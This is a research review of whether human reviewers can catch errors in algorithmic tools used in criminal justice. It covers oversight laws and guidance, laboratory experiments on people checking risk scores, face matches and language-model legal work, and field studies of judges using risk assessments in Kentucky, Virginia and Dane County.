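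Earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office ruled out rubber-stamping. Green reports that this guidance and its EU counterpart treated very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that decisions were in effect automated. Unlike most of the rules, this test looks at what reviewers do, but agreement rates don't show whether reviewers catch the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 99% of the time and appear to be rubber-stamping, while a reviewer who overrode 100 cases at random would appear more diligent.

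Official guidance also relies on human review. Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for material produced in their name, whatever software they used. Police facial recognition searches depend on officers to assess each potential match. Few forces audit 1% of their searches. Even if all of them did, the audits would test the officers only if the auditors found out which accepted matches were wrong.

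### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required a list of concerns about COMPAS to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Indiana's Supreme Court had earlier relied on judges' discretion when it approved the use of risk scores in 2010.

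Green sees a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling. A score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use one that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway.

A judge who can't decide between probation and prison might reasonably give some weight to a low score. The court could argue that a score may tip a close case like this without determining sentences in general, but the score would still have changed the sentence, and the court could not uphold it on the ground it used for Loomis's. A judge's belief that the score made no difference is also weak evidence, because people in studies Green cites did not notice that an algorithm had influenced them.

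The list of concerns has a similar weakness. A judge who reads it learns that COMPAS may be wrong or biased, but not whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. The court did not ask for evidence that reading such warnings makes judges better at discounting bad scores.

### Police reports in California and Utah

California's law on AI-written police reports gives evaluators much more to examine. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive, the report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

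These records would supply most of the information that is lost because Draft One doesn't keep its drafts. An auditor in California who also had the recording could work out how many false statements the officer removed, but the law doesn't require anyone to do this. The law requires the agency to record which footage the tool used but not to keep the footage, so whether an audit is possible will depend on other rules about keeping recordings.

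Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, said that AI hallucinations (statements the model makes up) happen "at significant rates" (Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*). If he is right, the accuracy of reports depends heavily on how carefully officers read the drafts before signing them. A signature makes it easier to hold an officer responsible for a false report, but it is poor evidence that the officer read the draft closely.

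Utah's law on disclosing AI use in police reports was already in force when California passed its own, although Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes California as the first state to require this kind of disclosure. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on police records that generative AI helped to write, and requires each agency to have a policy on its use. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*, the law took effect on 7 May 2025 and also requires the author to certify that the record is accurate. A later bill in the Utah Legislature words the certificate as a statement that the author has read and reviewed the record for accuracy, which an officer could honestly sign even after missing a mistake.

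In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least these two states had laws on AI-written reports and that there was no consistent national framework. Companies and some police agencies told the reporters that officers are responsible for reviewing and approving what the tools produce. Green warned about this division of responsibility, in which the vendor supplies the draft and the officer takes the blame for its errors.

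### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The most thorough American guidance is the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026). The council is a nonpartisan policy organisation, and a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court chairs the task force behind the guidance. The guidance defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer could have all six and still miss most errors.

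Under the framework, agencies should record every override and the reason for it, and publish how often operators override the tool and why. The reasons may be more useful than the rate. If probation officers repeatedly report that scores counted dismissed charges, the agency has found a fault it can fix. But the log won't include errors that reviewers missed, so agencies can't use it to count them.

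For tools that pose a substantial risk, such as those that influence arrest, bail or sentencing, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a full reassessment every year. It also recommends validation by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, with published results. M-25-21 is less strict because it accepts a reviewer from inside the agency. But the council's framework defines independent validation as testing the AI system, so a validator could follow it without observing a judge or an officer.

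The recommended pilot comes closer to testing oversight because it would show how staff and the tool perform together. Agencies would try the tool in their real working environment and compare the results with current practice. If the results were poor, the agency would still need to find out whether the tool made too many errors or staff caught too few.

Agencies are free to ignore the framework, and many could not carry it out alone. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, reports the conclusions of a Stanford Law School team that worked with the task force. The team expects most agencies to lack the staff to evaluate AI tools, while vendors sell directly to practitioners who lack the time and expertise to do so. Wroblewski proposes a permanent public body that would test high-impact tools, publish the results and help agencies that can't afford their own experts. Such a body could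 also test reviewers for less money than thousands of agencies would spend designing their own studies. In March 2026, however, the White House proposed light federal regulation that would override state AI laws, which could put laws like California's at risk.

### What each text requires

| Text | What the reviewer must do | Must anybody test whether review works? | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
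| GDPR, Article 22 | Take some part in the decision | No | Data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Understand the tool, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to override or stop it | Unclear: oversight must be effective, but the articles set no test | Developers or outside assessors, then market surveillance authorities |
| US Memorandum M-25-21 | Complete training and assessment, and intervene where suitable | Partly: agencies must assess operators, but choose what to measure | The agency, which reports to the White House budget office |
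| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Be meaningfully involved in the decision | No | The data protection regulator |
| UK police face searches | Visually assess every potential match | No | Forces, which are supposed to audit 1% of searches |
| *State v. Loomis* | Use discretion, and not let COMPAS determine the sentence | No | Appeal courts, one case at a time |
| California SB 524 | Review the report and sign that its facts are true | No, but the agency must keep the AI draft | The law names no auditor |
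| Utah S.B. 180 | Certify that the record is accurate | No | The agency, through staff discipline |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework (voluntary) | Review with enough time, information, training and authority, and record overrides | Not separately from the tool | The agency, with outside experts for substantial-risk tools |

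## Laboratory experiments on people checking algorithmic outputs

Policies on human oversight assume that reviewers can catch a tool's errors. Laboratory experiments can test this because the researcher knows the right answers and can choose which outputs will be wrong. Suppose a researcher shows an analyst 100 face matches, 20 of them wrong. If the analyst rejects 14 of the wrong matches and 8 of the right ones, the detection rate is 70% and the false override rate is 10%. A police force rarely learns which accepted matches were wrong, so it can seldom calculate either rate unless it plants errors in live work.

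The researcher can also give two groups the same cases and show the tool's output to only one group. Comparing the groups separates the tool's influence from ordinary disagreement, which made the override rate in Dane County hard to interpret.

A single outcome can't settle whether a risk prediction was wrong, so researchers grade predictions over many cases, often with the formula 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the person does not reoffend and 0.51 if they do. Participants paid by this formula earn the most, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

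### Improving on a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American felony defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. A randomly selected 304 participants also saw a score from a model with an AUC of 0.67, which the researchers had built to resemble real bail tools.

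| | Average grade | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but most would have done better by copying it. On their own 25 cases, 64% of those who saw it did worse than the score, and only 24% did better.

The participants had little chance to contribute, though, because they saw only the five facts that the model used, plus race and gender, and none of what a judge may notice in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory profiles contain only consistent and relevant information, so the participants also faced fewer distractions than a judge does.

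Other studies also suggest that lay people add little. Dressel and Farid (2018) reported that lay people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) combined Dressel and Farid's human predictions with the COMPAS scores. The people and COMPAS disagreed about many defendants, but combining them did not predict reoffending significantly better.

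Green and Chen also asked participants how accurate the score was. The answers were unrelated to its accuracy on the 25 defendants each participant saw, and the participants who were most confident in their own predictions tended to perform worst. Participants could hardly have answered the question about the score, since nobody told them the outcomes and the score's accuracy varied between them only because they saw different defendants. But a bail judge is in much the same position if nobody tells her what happened to the people she released.

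Participants had some idea of how strongly the score influenced them. This conflicts with the studies Green later cited, in which people did not notice an algorithm's influence.

### Different use by race

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing predictions about the same defendant from people who saw the score and people who didn't. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the score is 60%, and people who see it average 52%, the score has moved the average prediction 12 of the 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence they found was 0.61.

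When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54), but its influence was equal for both groups when it was lower. Participants also went above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants.

The defendant's race did not itself predict these departures from the score. Participants raised their risk estimates for people with more prior arrests and convictions, which the score had already counted. If a man's six convictions helped raise his score to 60%, a reviewer who adds ten percentage points because of those convictions counts them twice. Black defendants were more likely to have long records, so this error affected them more.

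The effect was small. Where the score was higher, it raised predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. The score also reduced false positives in both groups, but people who saw it still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants, about twice the 9.0% for white defendants.

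### Better predictions, different decisions

A risk score can also change how much risk a reviewer will tolerate. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 lay people who made decisions about bail or government home improvement loans. They compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk to separate changes in people's risk estimates from changes in how people used those estimates.

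The scores improved people's predictions in both settings. In the bail task, they also made people more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they made people more cautious at every level of risk and reduced aid by 8.3%. A test of oversight that measured only predictions would have shown an improvement and missed these changes. Whether the changes in bail decisions are bad depends on how a community weighs liberty against crime, but nobody had chosen a stricter bail policy.

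Experiments with legal participants have had broadly similar results. Green and Chen describe one in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. In another, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw the assessment. Neither study can show whether the assessment changed participants' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

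### Whose advice people take

People often keep their first answer after seeing an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. This figure and an influence of 0.61 measure different things. The 7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the participant already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

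In one task from *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), participants guessed whether people at a speed-dating event wanted a second date, saw a program's prediction and could then change their answer. They rated programs that made humanlike errors as more accurate and useful, and were more likely to accept those programs' advice when it contradicted their own guess. This is a problem for oversight because reviewers are least able to catch a tool's errors when they would make the same errors themselves.

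### Lay people and professionals in Catalonia

Most participants in these experiments were online workers. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to 541 online workers and 68 people with relevant training. Of those 68, 39 were professionals from fields such as psychology and criminology, and 29 were data scientists and students. Some of the professionals used RisCanvi, the risk tool in Catalan prisons, in their work.

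After three practice cases, participants assessed 11 prisoners. For each one, they read 23 facts and predicted whether he would return to prison for a violent crime within two years. Most participants then saw the prediction of a machine learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own.

The trained participants' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the tool's prediction. In the second round of online workers, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.67 for those who saw risk as a percentage and from 0.61 to 0.62 for those who saw a score out of ten. The tool's AUC on these cases was 0.75, so the trained participants, too, would have done better on average by copying it.

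Professionals and criminology students revised 37% of their predictions, online workers 26% and data scientists 13%. The professionals weren't necessarily more deferential to the tool. The trained participants' first predictions were generally further from the tool's, which gave them more to revise. Some professionals also thought they were using the real RisCanvi, despite instructions to the contrary.

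Portela and colleagues provide at most suggestive evidence for their conclusion that online workers are a poor substitute for professionals. Only 3 of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, which leaves 24 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, so ranking one pair differently changes a participant's AUC by about 0.04. The trained participants in the main comparison started with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.09 higher than the online groups, and a later group of 14 professionals started lower.

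In discussions after the experiment, professionals said that when filling in the real tool, they sometimes raised one item and lowered another until the score matched their own view. The experiment could not capture this practice, which in effect overrides the tool without leaving an override in the records.

### Checking face matches

Face matching allows a cleaner test because every answer is right or wrong. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database and listed the most similar faces, and participants decided whether any of them was the applicant. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult applicants and more than 60% of those for children.

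Passport officers who used the facial recognition system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points, perhaps because of their training, or because the job attracts and keeps people who are good at it. The task closely resembles a search of the Police National Database, where the Home Office relies on officers to reject wrong candidates. Both systems pick out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture, so reviewing their results is harder than comparing random faces.

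Seeing an earlier decision also changes how people judge a pair of faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate whether two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label, "same" or "different", presented as the decision of either a computer or a person. The label shifted ratings by about one step on the response scale, regardless of the stated source.

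The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the labels changed how readily they called a pair a match. A "same" label would therefore lead a reviewer to accept more matches, both correct and incorrect. Labels from a human source had the same effect, so warning officers about computers in particular probably wouldn't help. It might help to hide the earlier decision until the officer has made her own.

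### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

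Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, found the same effect in face matching. Participants missed a larger share of mismatched faces when 10% of the pairs were mismatches than when 50% were. Letting people correct their answers or take a second look did not remove the effect. Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010), in *Finding needles in haystacks*, did not find this effect, using photographs taken on the same day. Papesh and Goldinger's photographs were taken more than a year apart on average, which is closer to police work.

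The effect gives some support to the idea that better tools lead to worse checking, but better tools may still let fewer errors through. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers miss 20% of them, so 20 get past. If a better tool makes 10 errors and reviewers miss half, only 5 get past. More errors get past only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. If the better tool made 50 errors and reviewers missed 45% of them, about 22 would get past, slightly more than with the worse tool.

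These experiments weaken the claim that the reviewer is a strong safeguard. About 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were wrong, which makes wrong alerts rarer than the targets in any of the experiments. A test in which half the matches are wrong would probably overstate how often officers catch wrong alerts in practice.

The direction of a reviewer's bias depends on which outcome is rare. If an officer searches a database with no match threshold and nearly every candidate is the wrong person, true matches are rare, and she may become too ready to reject them. Risk scores are different because their errors are common. Reviewers of these scores struggle mainly because they can't tell which predictions are bad.

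### Tests of remedies

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score. In March 2019, 1,156 online workers each assessed 40 defendants for bail under one of six conditions. The table compares the average grades available for four of these conditions with the grade for the score alone.

| What the participant saw | Average grade |
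|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 |
| The score | 0.774 |
| The score, then the real outcome after each prediction | 0.751 |
| The score only after making a first prediction, which she could then revise | 0.782 |
| The score alone | 0.803 |

Neither explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score nor filling it in as the default answer made a significant difference compared with only showing the score.

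Having people make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best, but the gain over simply showing the score was only 0.008. It also reduced the racial gap in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07 in cases where the score was higher than people's own estimates. Participants seem to have learned from the score, because even the predictions they made before seeing it were better than those of people who never saw one. Across the conditions, people earned higher grades where they matched the score more often, so predicting first may have helped largely by making them agree with it.

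Other experiments give less support to having people decide before they see a score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), by Fogliato and colleagues, compared people who saw a score at the start with people who predicted first, and found no sign that seeing it early pulled predictions towards it. In the second round of the Catalan study, online workers who expected the tool's help on the percentage scale made worse first predictions than those who did not (AUC of 0.58 versus 0.65). Portela and colleagues suggest that the workers expecting help may have put in less effort because they knew they could revise. The comparison group had only 17 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

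Feedback on outcomes, a simple form of training, backfired. After seeing the first result, many of Green and Chen's participants began to predict 0% or 100%, as though they could know who would reoffend. The share of predictions that matched the score fell from 43% to an average of 26%. Yet critics of Dressel and Farid's study think immediate feedback helped its participants do so well. One possible explanation is that feedback helps people choose between yes and no but makes them overconfident when they have to give a probability.

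None of these presentations helped people recognise a bad score. In the bail task, no group relied on the score more for defendants whose outcomes it predicted well, and three of the five groups that saw the score relied on it less for those defendants. A designer can therefore raise average accuracy without improving people's ability to recognise bad scores, which oversight policies depend on.

A more direct remedy might be to show reviewers how confident the tool is, though knowing that it is unsure helps only if they have a better basis for judgment. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with predictions of people's incomes. Participants relied on the model more when its reported confidence was high, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

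In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk of each of 50 defendants, and an algorithm then decided whether to show them a risk score. They predicted better than people who received advice according to a fixed rule. A court would find this selective advice harder to adopt, because a defendant could reasonably ask why the judge saw a score in his case and not in another.

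*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which the reviewer never sees the tool's output. The reviewer and the tool judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The paper reports that this procedure is more accurate than giving people the output as advice. Its data include an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 531 lay people predicted rearrest.

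Suppose a second person decides the cases where the first person and the tool disagree. Assume people are right 65% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The first person and the tool are both right in 45.5% of cases and disagree in 44%. The second person gets 65% of the disagreements right, which adds 28.6 percentage points and brings overall accuracy to about 74%. This is more accurate than a person or the tool alone, but almost half of all cases need a second reviewer. The benefit shrinks if people and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, and no one reviews the cases where both are wrong.

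### Language models and legal work

Checking a language model's output is a different problem, because the reviewer has to find false sentences in a fluent document. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had law students complete legal tasks with the reasoning model o1-preview, a legal product that retrieves source documents, or no AI. Both tools improved the students' work on several tasks. But students using o1-preview handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those using the legal product handed in about the same amount.

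The students could edit everything before submitting it, so any invented material in their answers remained after their checks. The researchers did not plant errors, so the results don't show what share of errors the students caught. The model is two years old, and newer ones may invent less. If they do, the low-prevalence effect suggests that lawyers could miss a larger share of what remains.

Jurors may also have to judge AI output, and PROBabLE Futures has run two mock jury trials with AI evidence. To learn whether jurors can spot a bad output, organisers would need to give some juries evidence already known to be wrong.

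### From the laboratory to the courtroom

The participants had little at stake. In the first bail experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents. A judge may face public anger if she releases a defendant who then kills someone, but few people hear about a defendant she detains needlessly. This could push her towards detention whatever the risk score, and a payment formula that treats both errors alike won't reproduce that pressure.

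Laboratory experiments also differ from real decisions in speed. Half the participants in that experiment finished the session, including a tutorial and two surveys, within about 12 minutes. Fogliato and colleagues found that people assessed most cases in under ten seconds. Some busy bail courts may not take much longer, but a parole board with a full file does. Volunteers also know researchers are watching, which may make them more careful than they would be at work.

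A 20-minute experiment can't show how people will use a tool after a year. A probation officer with 60 other cases may start to accept scores without reading the file, or she may learn which kinds of case the tool gets wrong.

Green and Chen defend using lay people in these experiments by arguing that judges show many of the same biases and that earlier laboratory results resembled what researchers had seen in real courts. Those are good reasons to use cheap experiments to find problems before an agency adopts a tool, but weaker reasons to rely on the exact numbers, since Fogliato and colleagues found that judges' decisions, unlike lay people's predictions, depended partly on things unrelated to the chance of rearrest.

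## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

Economists and legal scholars have followed judges after courts gave them risk scores, mainly in Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County and one other American jurisdiction. These studies come closest to testing human oversight in practice, because the judges decide real cases and have the final say. But outside a laboratory nobody knows in advance which scores are wrong, so each study needs a design that works without that knowledge.

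### Bail in Kentucky

In 2011 a Kentucky law made risk assessment a compulsory part of the bail decision, though judges could still depart from the result. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare bail before and after the law. This before-and-after design is the simplest and also the weakest, since any other change in Kentucky's courts at the time would affect the same figures.

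In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. The share of people released at all rose only slightly, perhaps because many of those required to post bail before the law had paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased, and Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities.

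According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. Judges therefore rejected most of the leniency the tool recommended.

One study suggests that Kentucky judges were not ignoring their risk assessment tool. Such a tool can give a judge both a prediction of risk and a recommendation about what to do. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which the judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, while the predictions stayed the same. If judges wanted only information about risk, the recommendations should have made no difference. But in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. If judges would otherwise have been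 lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation.

Albright suggests that judges face milder consequences for mistakes when they have followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official tool recommended release. This explanation is worrying for anyone who relies on human oversight, because a recommendation protects the judge just as well when it is wrong.

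The two studies can both be right. Albright's cases date from 2011 to 2013, so the recommendations could have influenced judges then and the effect could have worn off later.

A separate Kentucky program automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the increase in rearrests was small and not statistically significant. The program dealt with minor cases, so the 43% isn't comparable with the results of the 2011 law, but it shows that a rule can have a large effect on detention when judges don't have to agree to follow it.

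### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. The state's sentencing commission built a points table from a sample of 1,500 offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. The inputs included age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. Courts began using the table statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences.

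If an eligible defendant scored below a cut-off, the cover sheet of the judge's paperwork had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or, for a defendant facing prison, possibly a shorter jail sentence. The judge could disregard the recommendation without explaining why, because Virginia requires a written reason only for sentences outside its guidelines. The recommendation widened the range of acceptable sentences, but that range still included jail.

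Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, obtained the sentencing data through a public records request, so the commission had no obvious way to veto their findings. To find out whether judges paid attention to the tool, they used a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares defendants just below the cut-off with defendants just above it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only those below the cut-off get the tick, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the tick.

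Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges noticed the recommendation, but fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion received it.

The result also shows a kind of reliance on the tool that an override rate would not measure. A judge who weighed each person's risk would have little reason to treat two people a point apart so differently. Following the tick is defensible as state policy, since the state has to set a cutoff somewhere, but a judge who does so isn't checking the score. The judge had to turn to the later pages to find the exact score, which only ranked people and gave no probability of reoffending. In a survey of Virginia judges described in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"*, only 29% said they were very familiar with the tool,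 and 22% were unfamiliar or slightly familiar with it.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect of the reform by taking the change in sentences for people eligible for the tool and subtracting the change for people who were not. For example, if incarceration fell by 5 points in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. This *difference-in-differences* design removes any trend that affected both groups equally, which a before-and-after comparison like the one in Kentucky can't do.

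The risk tool had close to zero net effect on incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders, because shorter sentences for lower-scoring people offset longer ones for higher-scoring people. Locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced reoffending, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time.

### Whom Virginia's judges favoured

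Young defendants benefited most from judges' departures from the score. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young people high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The researchers compared what happened to defendants under 23 with what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
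|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

A judge can know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider him less blameworthy than a man of 40. A study that graded these judges only on predicting crime would count much of their leniency as error. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges make prediction mistakes for this reason. The argument is good for sentencing, where blame is supposed to matter, but weaker for bail hearings where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at those hearings too.

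Race is harder to defend as a reason for leniency. The study found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

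Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the risk assessment while they negotiate. Prosecutors therefore exercise some of what the study calls judicial discretion, and training judges to use the tool better would not change how prosecutors use theirs.

### Why reoffending did not fall in Virginia

One explanation is that judges were lenient towards young people and so declined to use age, one of the tool's most informative inputs. Stevenson and Doleac tested two others. One was that prison might have made higher-risk people more likely to reoffend later, offsetting the crimes it prevented while they were inside. The data did not support this, since incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing.

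The score might also have been too weak to help. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Like the official score, it could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but judges may already have known most of that. If so, it made sense for them to use the score less over time.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for people with high scores but offered no discount for low ones. Defendants just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But average sentences and incarceration rates fell after Virginia introduced the tool, because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores, an effect the tool's designers did not intend.

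Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. There were too few sex offenders for much further analysis, so Stevenson and Doleac's explanation remains a hypothesis.

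The final version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again reports no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its simulations suggest that following every diversion recommendation would have lowered incarceration and shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. The legislature's main aim was to keep low-risk people out of prison, so judges' discretion probably kept the state from fully achieving that aim.

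### The trial in Dane County

Researchers in the Dane County trial decided at random which bail cases came with the PSA, so the results don't depend on an assumption about trends. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2020) describe it as, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

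In the interim set of 1,891 cases, seeing the PSA did not significantly reduce commissioners' errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result held across gender and race.

The paper also reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that figure appears to be how often commissioners who had not seen it made the choice it recommended. Commissioners who had seen it agreed with it about 75% of the time, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5 or 6 percentage points.

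Ben-Michael and colleagues then compared decisions made by the commissioner alone, by the commissioner with the PSA, and by the PSA alone. The third is hard to evaluate because no defendant in the trial had his bail set by the PSA alone. But the PSA's recommendation matches the commissioner's decision in most cases, so any difference in accuracy between the two must come from the cases where they differ.

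Suppose the PSA and the commissioner disagree in 300 of 1,000 cases. In 220 of these, the PSA recommends cash bail but the commissioner grants release on a signature, and 60 of the 220 people reoffend. Following the PSA would have corrected 60 errors and created 160 new ones, a net increase of 100. In the other 80 cases, the PSA recommends release on a signature but the commissioner imposes cash bail, so nobody can see whether those people would have reoffended if released on a signature. Following the PSA in these cases would have avoided 80 errors if none would have reoffended, and added 80 if all would have. The PSA alone therefore makes between 20 and 180 more errors than the commissioner, whatever the missing outcomes were.

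In the real disagreements, the PSA was also usually harsher than the commissioner, and the PSA alone made more errors overall. However, the ranking depends on values as well as data. In the 220 visible cases above, a court that considered a new crime three times as bad as a needless cash bail would prefer the PSA, because avoiding 60 crimes would then outweigh 160 needless bails.

The analysis also simplifies the commissioners' decisions. Besides choosing the type of bail, they could order monitoring, drug testing or stay-away conditions. If the PSA helped them decide whom to monitor, comparing signature bonds with cash bail would not show that effect.

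### Bail judges and their overrides

The commissioners' choices in the Dane County trial did not improve on average, but a few judges could still use their discretion well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined the quality of each bail judge's overrides. They studied decisions in one American city from October 2016, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published their working paper.

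What detained defendants would have done if released could not be observed directly. But cases were randomly assigned, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants, so researchers could use a lenient judge's cases to estimate the outcomes missing from a strict judge's. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 people, and 9 of them fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. A more lenient judge releases 80, and 16 fail. The extra 20 releases brought 7 extra failures, so people whom the strict judge would probably have detained fail about 35% of the time.

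Researchers can extend this trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everybody. The further they extend it, the more the estimate depends on assuming that the trend continues, because even the most lenient judge would detain some defendants.

A researcher can use these estimates to check whether a judge overrides the right cases. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, 20 of whom would fail. If a judge detains 10 of the 100 at random, about 2 of those she detains would have failed, and she will have wrongly detained about 8. If 6 of the 10 would have failed, she has probably noticed something that the algorithm missed.

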